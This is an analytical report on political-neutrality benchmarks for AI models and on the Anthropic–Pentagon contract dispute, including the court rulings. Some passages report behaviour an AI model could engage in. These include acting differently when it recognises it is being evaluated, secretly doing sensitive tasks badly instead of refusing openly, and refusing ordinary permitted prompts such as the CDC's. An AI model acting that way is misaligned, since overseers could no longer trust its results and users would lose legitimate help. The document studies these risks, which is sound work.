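| Developer | Models compared | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
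|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | 42.6% → 38.0% | 86.8% → 76.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.7 | 29.8% → 39.3% | 59.0% → 64.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 40.2% → 40.5% | 85.3% → 72.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4.3 | 26.8% → 25.2% | 74.2% → 71.5% |

Only Anthropic's models clearly improved. The other three companies' models became less willing to answer directly, and their rhetoric became little or no more balanced. Scores also rose and fell between releases, so the apparent trend depends heavily on which two are compared. OpenAI's average across the two measures fell from 64.7 percent for GPT-5 to 43.0 percent for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2 percent for GPT-5.5. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of any frontier model tested, at 67.5 percent, while Grok 4.3 had one of the worst.

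A model's measured neutrality can vary with the language and wording of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* applied Anthropic's grading procedure to 11 models in 16 languages and found 14.5 percent of pairs uneven. The uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, and leaned the same way in every model. A separate test measured where each model's "neutral" passages fell between its own arguments for and against. The language of the prompt affected the result about five times as much as the choice of model, and the exact wording of the request affected it more than either. A federal office that serves Spanish speakers would therefore learn little from a model's English score.

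### What a developer gains by writing the test

Whoever designs a test decides what counts as bias. OpenAI derived its rubric and reference answers from its own Model Spec, so a model that follows the spec will tend to score well, whether or not an outsider would consider the spec neutral. Test designers also choose what to leave out, such as web search, and when to publish.

Phan and colleagues define balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both written by an AI model, so the choice of model determines where the midpoint falls. They tried four models. Three produced clearly different pairs at least 94 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so for only 11.7 percent of topics, and in a few cases it slanted the "right-wing" answer leftward or refused to write it. A midpoint based on GPT-5.5's answers would have been less trustworthy.

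Measured neutrality also depends on which model does the grading. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. In *Clash of Languages*, three AI judges from different developers graded the same pairs, and the share they rated even-handed ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 percent depending on the judge. That spread is wider than the gap between first and fourth place in Anthropic's 2025 results.

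It is less clear that AI graders favor their own makers' models. Anthropic's test ranked Gemini and Grok above Claude, which would be unexpected if the test were rigged in Claude's favor. When Phan and colleagues repeated their evaluation with four graders, three of them, including Claude, ranked Claude last among the frontier models, and GPT-5.5 ranked Grok 4.3 last.

Anthropic also released its prompts and grading instructions, which let outsiders rerun the test and find that Grok's score had fallen. OpenAI's announcement gives sample prompts and a shortened version of the grading instructions, enough to understand the method but not to repeat it exactly. A seller's own test is much more useful to a buyer if anyone can run it.

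### Training to a fixed test

Publishing a test has a drawback, because a developer can then train a model on very similar questions. This need not involve cheating. OpenAI says openly that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Under the definition used earlier, the evaluation is therefore part of an alignment target, though one that OpenAI set for itself.

Developers can easily produce practice material for a neutrality test. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, generated 3,240 new prompt pairs from the topic categories and task types in Anthropic's dataset. They were studying how models learn from flawed examples, so they trained a small Llama model on deliberately slanted articles. Its even-handedness score fell from 82.0 percent to 49.8 percent. When they labeled each training article with its slant and then asked the model for unbiased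 writing, the score rose to 64.8 percent. A developer could use the same method with balanced articles to raise a model's score. The researchers caution that a Claude model wrote the training articles and a related model graded the results, so the grader may have favored a familiar style.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts and rewarded it for balanced framing and direct answers. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82 to 98 percent, above every frontier model they tried. The training prompts did not include Anthropic's and were worded quite differently. The model's forced policy choices also moved toward the center, from −8.1 to −5.0. The model seems to have learned something more general than how to pass one test.

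If a small model can reach 98 percent after training on 1,000 prompts, any developer can. This suggests that even-handedness takes little training, which helps buyers who want even-handed models but makes it harder for them to tell sellers apart by score. Buyers also can't learn much from a score near the ceiling about the unevenness that remains. Mythos 5.1's score of 98.3 percent is equivalent to about 23 uneven pairs out of 1,350.

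A system prompt can improve one measure of neutrality while worsening another. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer app. The instructions raised sentiment consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 percent but lowered helpfulness consistency from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, leaving the average almost unchanged. The model became more balanced mainly by giving both sides less of what they asked for. A seller that reported only sentiment consistency would appear to have made progress.

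A model might also recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. The audits covered general conduct rather than politics, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for not saying how the behavior changed. Still, stock requests to argue for and against the same policy are presumably among the easier tests to spot. An agency can reduce both problems by having its staff write new prompts in their own words, which the GSA clause does not prevent.

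### Did the purchasing rules cause any of this?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic starts training Claude for even-handedness, by its own account |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's Model Spec includes the principle "Seek the truth together" |
| May 8, 2025 | Hall, Westwood and Grimmer's results show that both parties' voters see a left slant |
| July 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14319 |
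| October 9, 2025 | OpenAI publishes its test |
| November 13, 2025 | Anthropic publishes its test and describes a rewritten system prompt |
| December 11, 2025 | OMB tells agencies what to ask sellers for |
| January 2026 | Anthropic publishes its new constitution |
| March 11, 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies |
| October 19, 2026 | The GSA clause becomes mandatory for new contracts |

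Both tests appeared after the order and before OMB's guidance. Fortune observed that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality just as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". It also reported changes to Claude itself. Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to ask for neutral terms. The prompt also included an instruction to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view well enough that people who hold it would accept the description. Anthropic had also trained Claude not to sway users on high-stakes political questions.

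If Anthropic began that training in early 2024, as it says, the order cannot have been the origin. But the company has an interest in presenting neutrality as a long-held principle rather than a concession, and outsiders have no training records to check. Its early models' scores fit the claim only loosely. On Phan and colleagues' measures, Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had the most balanced rhetoric of any Claude model tested, at 48.6 percent, and by far the lowest helpfulness, at 24.4. It treated the two sides alike largely by hedging with both, which could reflect an early attempt at even-handedness or the general caution of models from that period. Even if the date is right, the order could still have led Anthropic to do more, or to do it sooner.

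OpenAI said its test came from a "months-long effort" and gave users' trust as the reason, without mentioning the order. Since the work took months and ended in early October, it may well have begun before late July. Every developer also had a commercial motive by then, because the survey of readers had found that people preferred answers from models told to be neutral.

Phan and colleagues' results do not show the pattern expected if federal rules had driven training. In that case, scores should have improved across the companies that sell to agencies, and most of all after December 2025, when the rules became more detailed. Only Anthropic clearly improved, and it spent part of that period in open conflict with the Pentagon. Grok's score on the best-known neutrality test fell to 53 percent while xAI was selling the model to agencies, and there is no public sign that xAI lost a contract because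 of it. These results stop in the spring of 2026, so they cannot show any effect of the Energy Department's clause or GSA's.

The order more plausibly affected what the companies published and how soon, since a seller that expects questions about bias has good reason to have a measurement ready. Anthropic's test may also have influenced the government's requirements. OMB's memorandum, issued four weeks after Anthropic released the test, mentions paired prompts, as does the Energy Department's clause. Paired prompts predate Anthropic's test, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove influence. But federal buyers now ask for a kind of test that Anthropic, one of their largest potential suppliers, had already designed, run and passed.

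## Permitted uses and refusals in military contracts

In the fall of 2025, while Anthropic was preparing to publish its neutrality test, it was negotiating with the Pentagon over what the military could do with Claude. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, as do the court papers.) Anthropic prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The talks broke down in February 2026. The disputed contract terms had nothing to do with political slant, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had framed the dispute as a fight against "woke AI", as Defense One's *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise* recounts.

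### Forbidden uses, trained refusals and blocked outputs

A soldier may get no answer from a model because the contract forbids the use, because the model learned in post-training to decline the task, or because a classifier blocks the output. People who complained about Anthropic's "guardrails" could have meant any of these.

The D.C. Circuit, which heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over its exclusion, divided the company's restrictions into three kinds, the first being those it trains into the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard the other lawsuit, drew similar distinctions. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time, and the usage policy, and describes how these differ in Claude Gov, the version of the model for national security users.

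If an intelligence analyst asked Claude Gov to search purchased phone-location data for everyone who attended a series of protests in Ohio, the request would probably breach Anthropic's military terms, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. But the district court called the prohibition "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or the scores, so it would learn of the breach only if somebody told it.

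If the parties then deleted the prohibition, the analyst could make the request without breaching the contract, provided the request was lawful. The deletion would not change the model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that training on Claude's constitution teaches the model to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". Claude might therefore decline to list the protesters with or without the prohibition.

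Claude's reluctance to give political opinions is a clearer example of a refusal that doesn't depend on the contract. In the Brookings quizzes described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not choose between political positions and called this "a firm boundary", according to Defense One. Asking a chatbot what it thinks about taxes is already permitted, so a military user whose contract allowed every lawful use would presumably have received the same reply as the researchers.

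A classifier can block an answer that both the contract and the model would allow. OpenAI's military agreement permits "all lawful purposes", but *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the company will run and update its own classifiers. Suppose a military cyber team asks an OpenAI model to explain malware found on the team's network. The contract permits the work and the model starts to answer, but a classifier meant to stop people from writing malware blocks the explanation. OpenAI could fix this by adjusting the classifier, without amending the contract or retraining the model.

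It can be hard to tell which control caused a refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The district court's description would fit either a trained refusal or a block by a classifier. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for public health work, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The government still cited the incident repeatedly in its briefs as evidence that Claude might fail when an agency needed it.

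### From a $200 million agreement to exclusion

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always contained the two exclusions, and according to the district court, the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

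The disagreement began when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all of its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the same two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging arguments and draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on December 4, 2025.

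In a memorandum on AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general rule by directing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. The directive appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". After the memorandum, an official who accepted Anthropic's exclusions would have been going against the secretary's written instructions.

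Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

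Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation soon afterward.

On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The formal notice reached Anthropic the same day, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products. According to MeriTalk, defense contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere. Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled under different statutes and reached opposite conclusions about the exclusion.

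### Why the Pentagon wanted the restrictions gone

The department's most practical concern was uncertainty during an operation. On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. An Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), notes that press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the one in Venezuela. Michael wrote that the episode left "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the exclusion that the company did not object to the use.

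Even a misunderstanding of this kind is a problem for a commander, who needs to know beforehand what a tool will do. The boundary of "lethal autonomous warfare" is also unclear. A system that picks out targets for a human to approve is probably permitted, but it is less clear whether it still would be if the human had only four seconds to decide. Michael also stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. If so, the arrangement would have been unworkable in combat.

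The department also worried about future versions of Claude. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the military, and that a delivered model doesn't change on its own. But the department will want newer models, and each will have new training. At the appeals hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas remarked that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). His majority opinion held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

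The Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before approving it for use, but they could miss a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances, which might include the most serious ones.

Another argument is based on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a program's money, but neither can easily overrule a company's usage policy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". If the department uses several suppliers, it might also have to track a different list of forbidden missions for each model.

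Some of the government's reasons were weaker. Michael's memorandum warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Every frontier developer trains restrictions into its models and releases new versions, so the concern about future training applies equally to the suppliers the Pentagon kept.

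Signing a contract for every lawful use would not have removed any of Claude's refusals, but it would have changed the bargaining over them. The department could have called a refusal a defect and asked Anthropic to fix it, whereas under a contract with exclusions Anthropic could have defended the same refusal as company policy.

### Why Anthropic kept two exclusions

Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. The D.C. Circuit described a possible deployment in which Claude, on its own, identifies a target, determines that the conditions for attacking it are met, and launches the strike. Amodei argued that current models could not do this reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Unlike a bad summary, which an analyst can check, a strike can't be undone. He told the department that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave"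 and were not meant to second-guess its expertise in running operations. Crane manufacturers set load limits for much the same reason, without claiming control over what their customers build.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Many legal limits on watching Americans date from a time when agencies could collect far more than their staff could read. A model can read all of it and combine scattered records about one person into a detailed profile. The company also saw a technical risk that Claude would end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

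Anthropic could also cite its record. In his public statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided against Anthropic. The Pentagon had used Claude under both exclusions from the start, and the district court noted that Anthropic's government customers had otherwise given only positive feedback on the model's performance.

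The reliability argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. It will weaken if models become accurate enough, and the Pentagon could then reasonably ask for test results in place of a ban. The objection to surveillance would remain even if Claude never made a mistake, because a perfectly reliable model would be better at surveillance. Anthropic itself told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company is free to sell on those terms, but the Pentagon's complaint about private vetoes is stronger against a limit based on values than against one based on what the product can safely do.

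The exclusions also gave less protection than one might assume from the dispute over them. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it relied on officials to obey the contract. That offered some assurance, because military lawyers read contracts and most staff try to follow them. But if an official had ignored the exclusions, the only technical barrier would have been Claude's trained refusals.

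### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. In late April, Google amended an existing contract to bring its Gemini models onto classified networks. By then xAI had also accepted "any lawful purpose" for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has published excerpts from its contract. Google's terms are known mostly from a report by The Information that other outlets have repeated, and xAI does not appear to have published its terms.

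| Developer | Permission | Exclusions | Who controls the safeguards | Can the government ask for changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Uses allowed by a military usage policy | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trains each version but cannot alter it after delivery | It can give feedback and make requests |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Intentional domestic surveillance; autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions where the rules require a human | OpenAI, with "full discretion" | The published terms give it no such right |
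| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reportedly, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google, but with a duty to help the government | Yes, for safety settings and filters |
| xAI | "Any lawful purpose" | None made public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The contract language is narrower. It bars using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the restriction has no effect if no rule requires human control.

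OpenAI relies on technical arrangements to make up the difference. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones, cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, and the company promises not to supply models without safety training. It argues that cloud deployment makes fully autonomous weapons impossible because they would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has lost its connection, but less clearly so of a weapon that can still receive instructions from a remote server. OpenAI's staff and classifiers would then have to detect the use and stop it.

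OpenAI also contrasted its approach with that of other laboratories, which it said had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. This description fits Claude Gov's monitor, which could not block anything, but not the training that Claude Gov retained. Anthropic's contract was stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing it once the model was delivered, whereas OpenAI kept much more control over the running system.

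The Pentagon excluded one supplier partly because it might interfere with its own model, and on the same day signed with another that can change its classifiers while the military is using them. This is most likely because the department cared more about who has the authority to decide than about who operates the technical controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have accepted the department's authority. According to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt, he told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

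Google gave the government more say over the safeguards. According to 9to5Google, the agreement requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request" and gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The word "assist" leaves unclear whether Google could refuse a request it considered dangerous.

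Google could probably meet most such requests for the Pentagon alone, without retraining Gemini. The reported wording, like OpenAI's published terms, does not require the company to retrain its model, so any trained refusals would remain.

The exclusions in Google's contract are also hard to interpret. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that they cover domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google's public statement has the same structure, and it is unclear whether human oversight would make only the weapons acceptable or the surveillance as well. Tom's Hardware reports that the system "shouldn't" be used in these ways. If the contract itself has "should not" where lawyers would normally write "shall not", the government could argue that the sentence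 is only a statement of intent. Critics told eWeek that the lack of a veto makes the exclusions largely symbolic.

Google can also limit its military work by declining projects, which doesn't require the Pentagon to agree to an exclusion. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. About 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal, but management went ahead. A similar protest in 2018 had led Google to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage.

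A buyer that gets a developer to remove refusals may still not get compliance. The model could accept a task and do it badly without disclosing it, and a contract that penalized only open refusals would not cover this. To detect it, the buyer would have to compare the quality of the model's work on sensitive tasks with its work on similar tasks that are not sensitive.

### What "lawful" settles and what it leaves open

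Under a lawful-use term, the developer can no longer withhold a use because it disapproves, and the government gains no right to a plainly illegal use. Many requests, such as the analyst's search for protesters, are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar data from a commercial broker without a warrant. Government lawyers can therefore argue that the purchase is lawful, and a developer that has accepted "any lawful use" has little contractual basis to object.

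OpenAI tried to close this gap on March 2, three days after it made its deal, by adding language that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired" personal information. The contract is now clearer than the law on purchased data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

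The amendment covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it might not cover a search aimed at foreigners that also gathers records on thousands of Americans. Anthropic had worried about similar accidental collection. The ban also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it prohibits only what is already illegal.

Few rules apply to autonomous weapons, and no federal statute bans them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and senior review for many systems, but it does not require a human to approve every strike. The Pentagon wrote this directive and can change it. If a developer's contract excludes only what Pentagon policy forbids, a change in that policy could matter more to the developer than a new law.

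OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which suggests that the parties meant to keep that version's testing requirements. The references to surveillance statutes are undated, as is the phrase about cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The government could argue that the parties would have dated those too if they had wanted to freeze them. Parts of the contract that OpenAI has not published might settle the question.

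Someone also has to decide what is lawful, often in secret and before a court has ruled. From 2006 the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk, under an interpretation of the Patriot Act that a secret court had approved. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized the program. A developer that had agreed to any lawful use in 2006 would have spent nine years supporting a program that the government believed was legal. OpenAI's cleared staff might learn of such a program and object, but Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and would have had no way of knowing about it.

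Changes in the law can also restrict the government. If Congress required a warrant for purchased location data, no lawful-use contract would permit the analyst's warrantless search, and developers wouldn't have to renegotiate. A developer's own exclusions, by contrast, bind only its customers. But when Google signed its agreement in April 2026, Axios reported that lawmakers were far from passing any limits on military AI.

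## The legal line between choosing a supplier and punishing one

Both courts that heard Anthropic's challenges accepted that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about whether the government had rejected a supplier or punished a critic. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1, under a different statute, that the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was lawful. The same constitutional principles apply to the federal neutrality rule, but no court has yet ruled on it.

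### The buyer's argument and the objection to it

The argument for the buyer runs as follows:

1. A government may choose what it buys and from whom.
2. A model's behavior is part of the product.
3. A government may therefore specify how the models it buys behave.
4. If a seller refuses, the government may buy from someone else.

The Supreme Court has long supported the government's freedom to choose its suppliers. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Court wrote that the government, like a private business, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Congress has since added rules on competition and the fair treatment of bidders, but agencies still define their own needs. Even Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

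A model's behavior is also part of the product. A clinic that buys a model to answer drug questions is paying for the answers, so a model that refuses to give them fails to meet the clinic's needs, whatever the developer's reasons. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes the institute's position that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage.

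The argument supports the government's right to stop buying from a seller, but not to order other companies to do the same. It also applies only to the models the government buys, but developers usually train one model for many customers.

Critics of the government's conduct mostly accept the four steps. They argue that a government may not use its contracts to punish a seller's speech, or to control what the seller says and does outside the contract. For example, an agency may set the menu in its own canteen and drop its caterer if the food is bad. It may not drop the caterer for attacking the agency's director in a letter to a newspaper, or make the caterer praise the director at other clients' events.

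### Government speech, conditions and retaliation

Courts separate legitimate purchasing from censorship using three doctrines from the First Amendment, which limits government power over other people's speech.

Under the government speech doctrine, those limits do not apply when the government speaks for itself. A health agency can pay for advertisements against smoking without also paying for advertisements that promote it. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the federal government fund family planning projects on the condition that they not counsel patients about abortion, and later decisions have explained *Rust* as a case about the government's own message. The Court has also warned against extending the doctrine too far, and in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) it held that registering a private trademark does not make it government speech.

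The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions prevents the government from making people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could have withheld. The leading recent case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, provided they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition, holding that Congress could decide what its money paid for but could not use it to make a group profess the government's beliefs as its own, including in work the government did not fund.

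The retaliation doctrine concerns the government's motive. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said his county had ended his contract because he kept criticizing its commissioners. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, though judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a buyer. This balancing test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had fired a teacher over a letter to a newspaper.

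Officials can't avoid the rule by acting through other companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA said a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun-rights views. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed.

### Why the California court found retaliation

Lin reviewed President Trump's order to federal agencies, a formal designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which is a Pentagon purchasing statute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defense.

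To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Deterrence was undisputed, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo by its negotiator, Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the memo Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion.

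The government replied that the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin doubted this for several reasons. Anthropic's two exclusions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the company, and nobody raised a designation until the dispute became public. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If that was the real fear, signing would not have removed it, so Anthropic's refusal can't fully explain what happened.

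The government also asked Lin to apply the more lenient balancing test for contractors. Lin held that the test covers a government acting as a buyer, for example by ending a contract, and that these measures went much further. In her view, Anthropic would have won under that test too, because the measures were far broader than the security concern. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer when asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

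Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would fail. Its own regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official running the negotiation. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

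Her remedy was narrower than her criticism. It does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

On the day he invoked § 3252, Hegseth signed a second designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 supply chain security act. The law firm Jones Walker notes that this statute applies across federal procurement. Challenges to designations under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

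The three judges had shown their leanings at the May hearing. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao and Katsas formed the majority, and Katsas wrote the opinion.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" show that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority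 focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean only declining to grant or allow.

Anthropic's free speech claim failed because, in the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. The due process claim failed because the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

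The refused term persuasively explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why the Pentagon needed a security designation, since a buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere. The government's best answer is that declining to buy Claude directly would not remove it from products that other contractors supply. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon bar such uses. When the government raised a similar point in California, Lin replied that the point was not in Michael's memo and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed able to deal with the problem.

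Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded from its wording and history that Congress had aimed it at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon thinks unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article".

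### How both rulings can stand

| Point | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | The president's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 exclusion |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Control over how the product works, whatever the motive |
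| Main motive found | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late, with no emergency to excuse it | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

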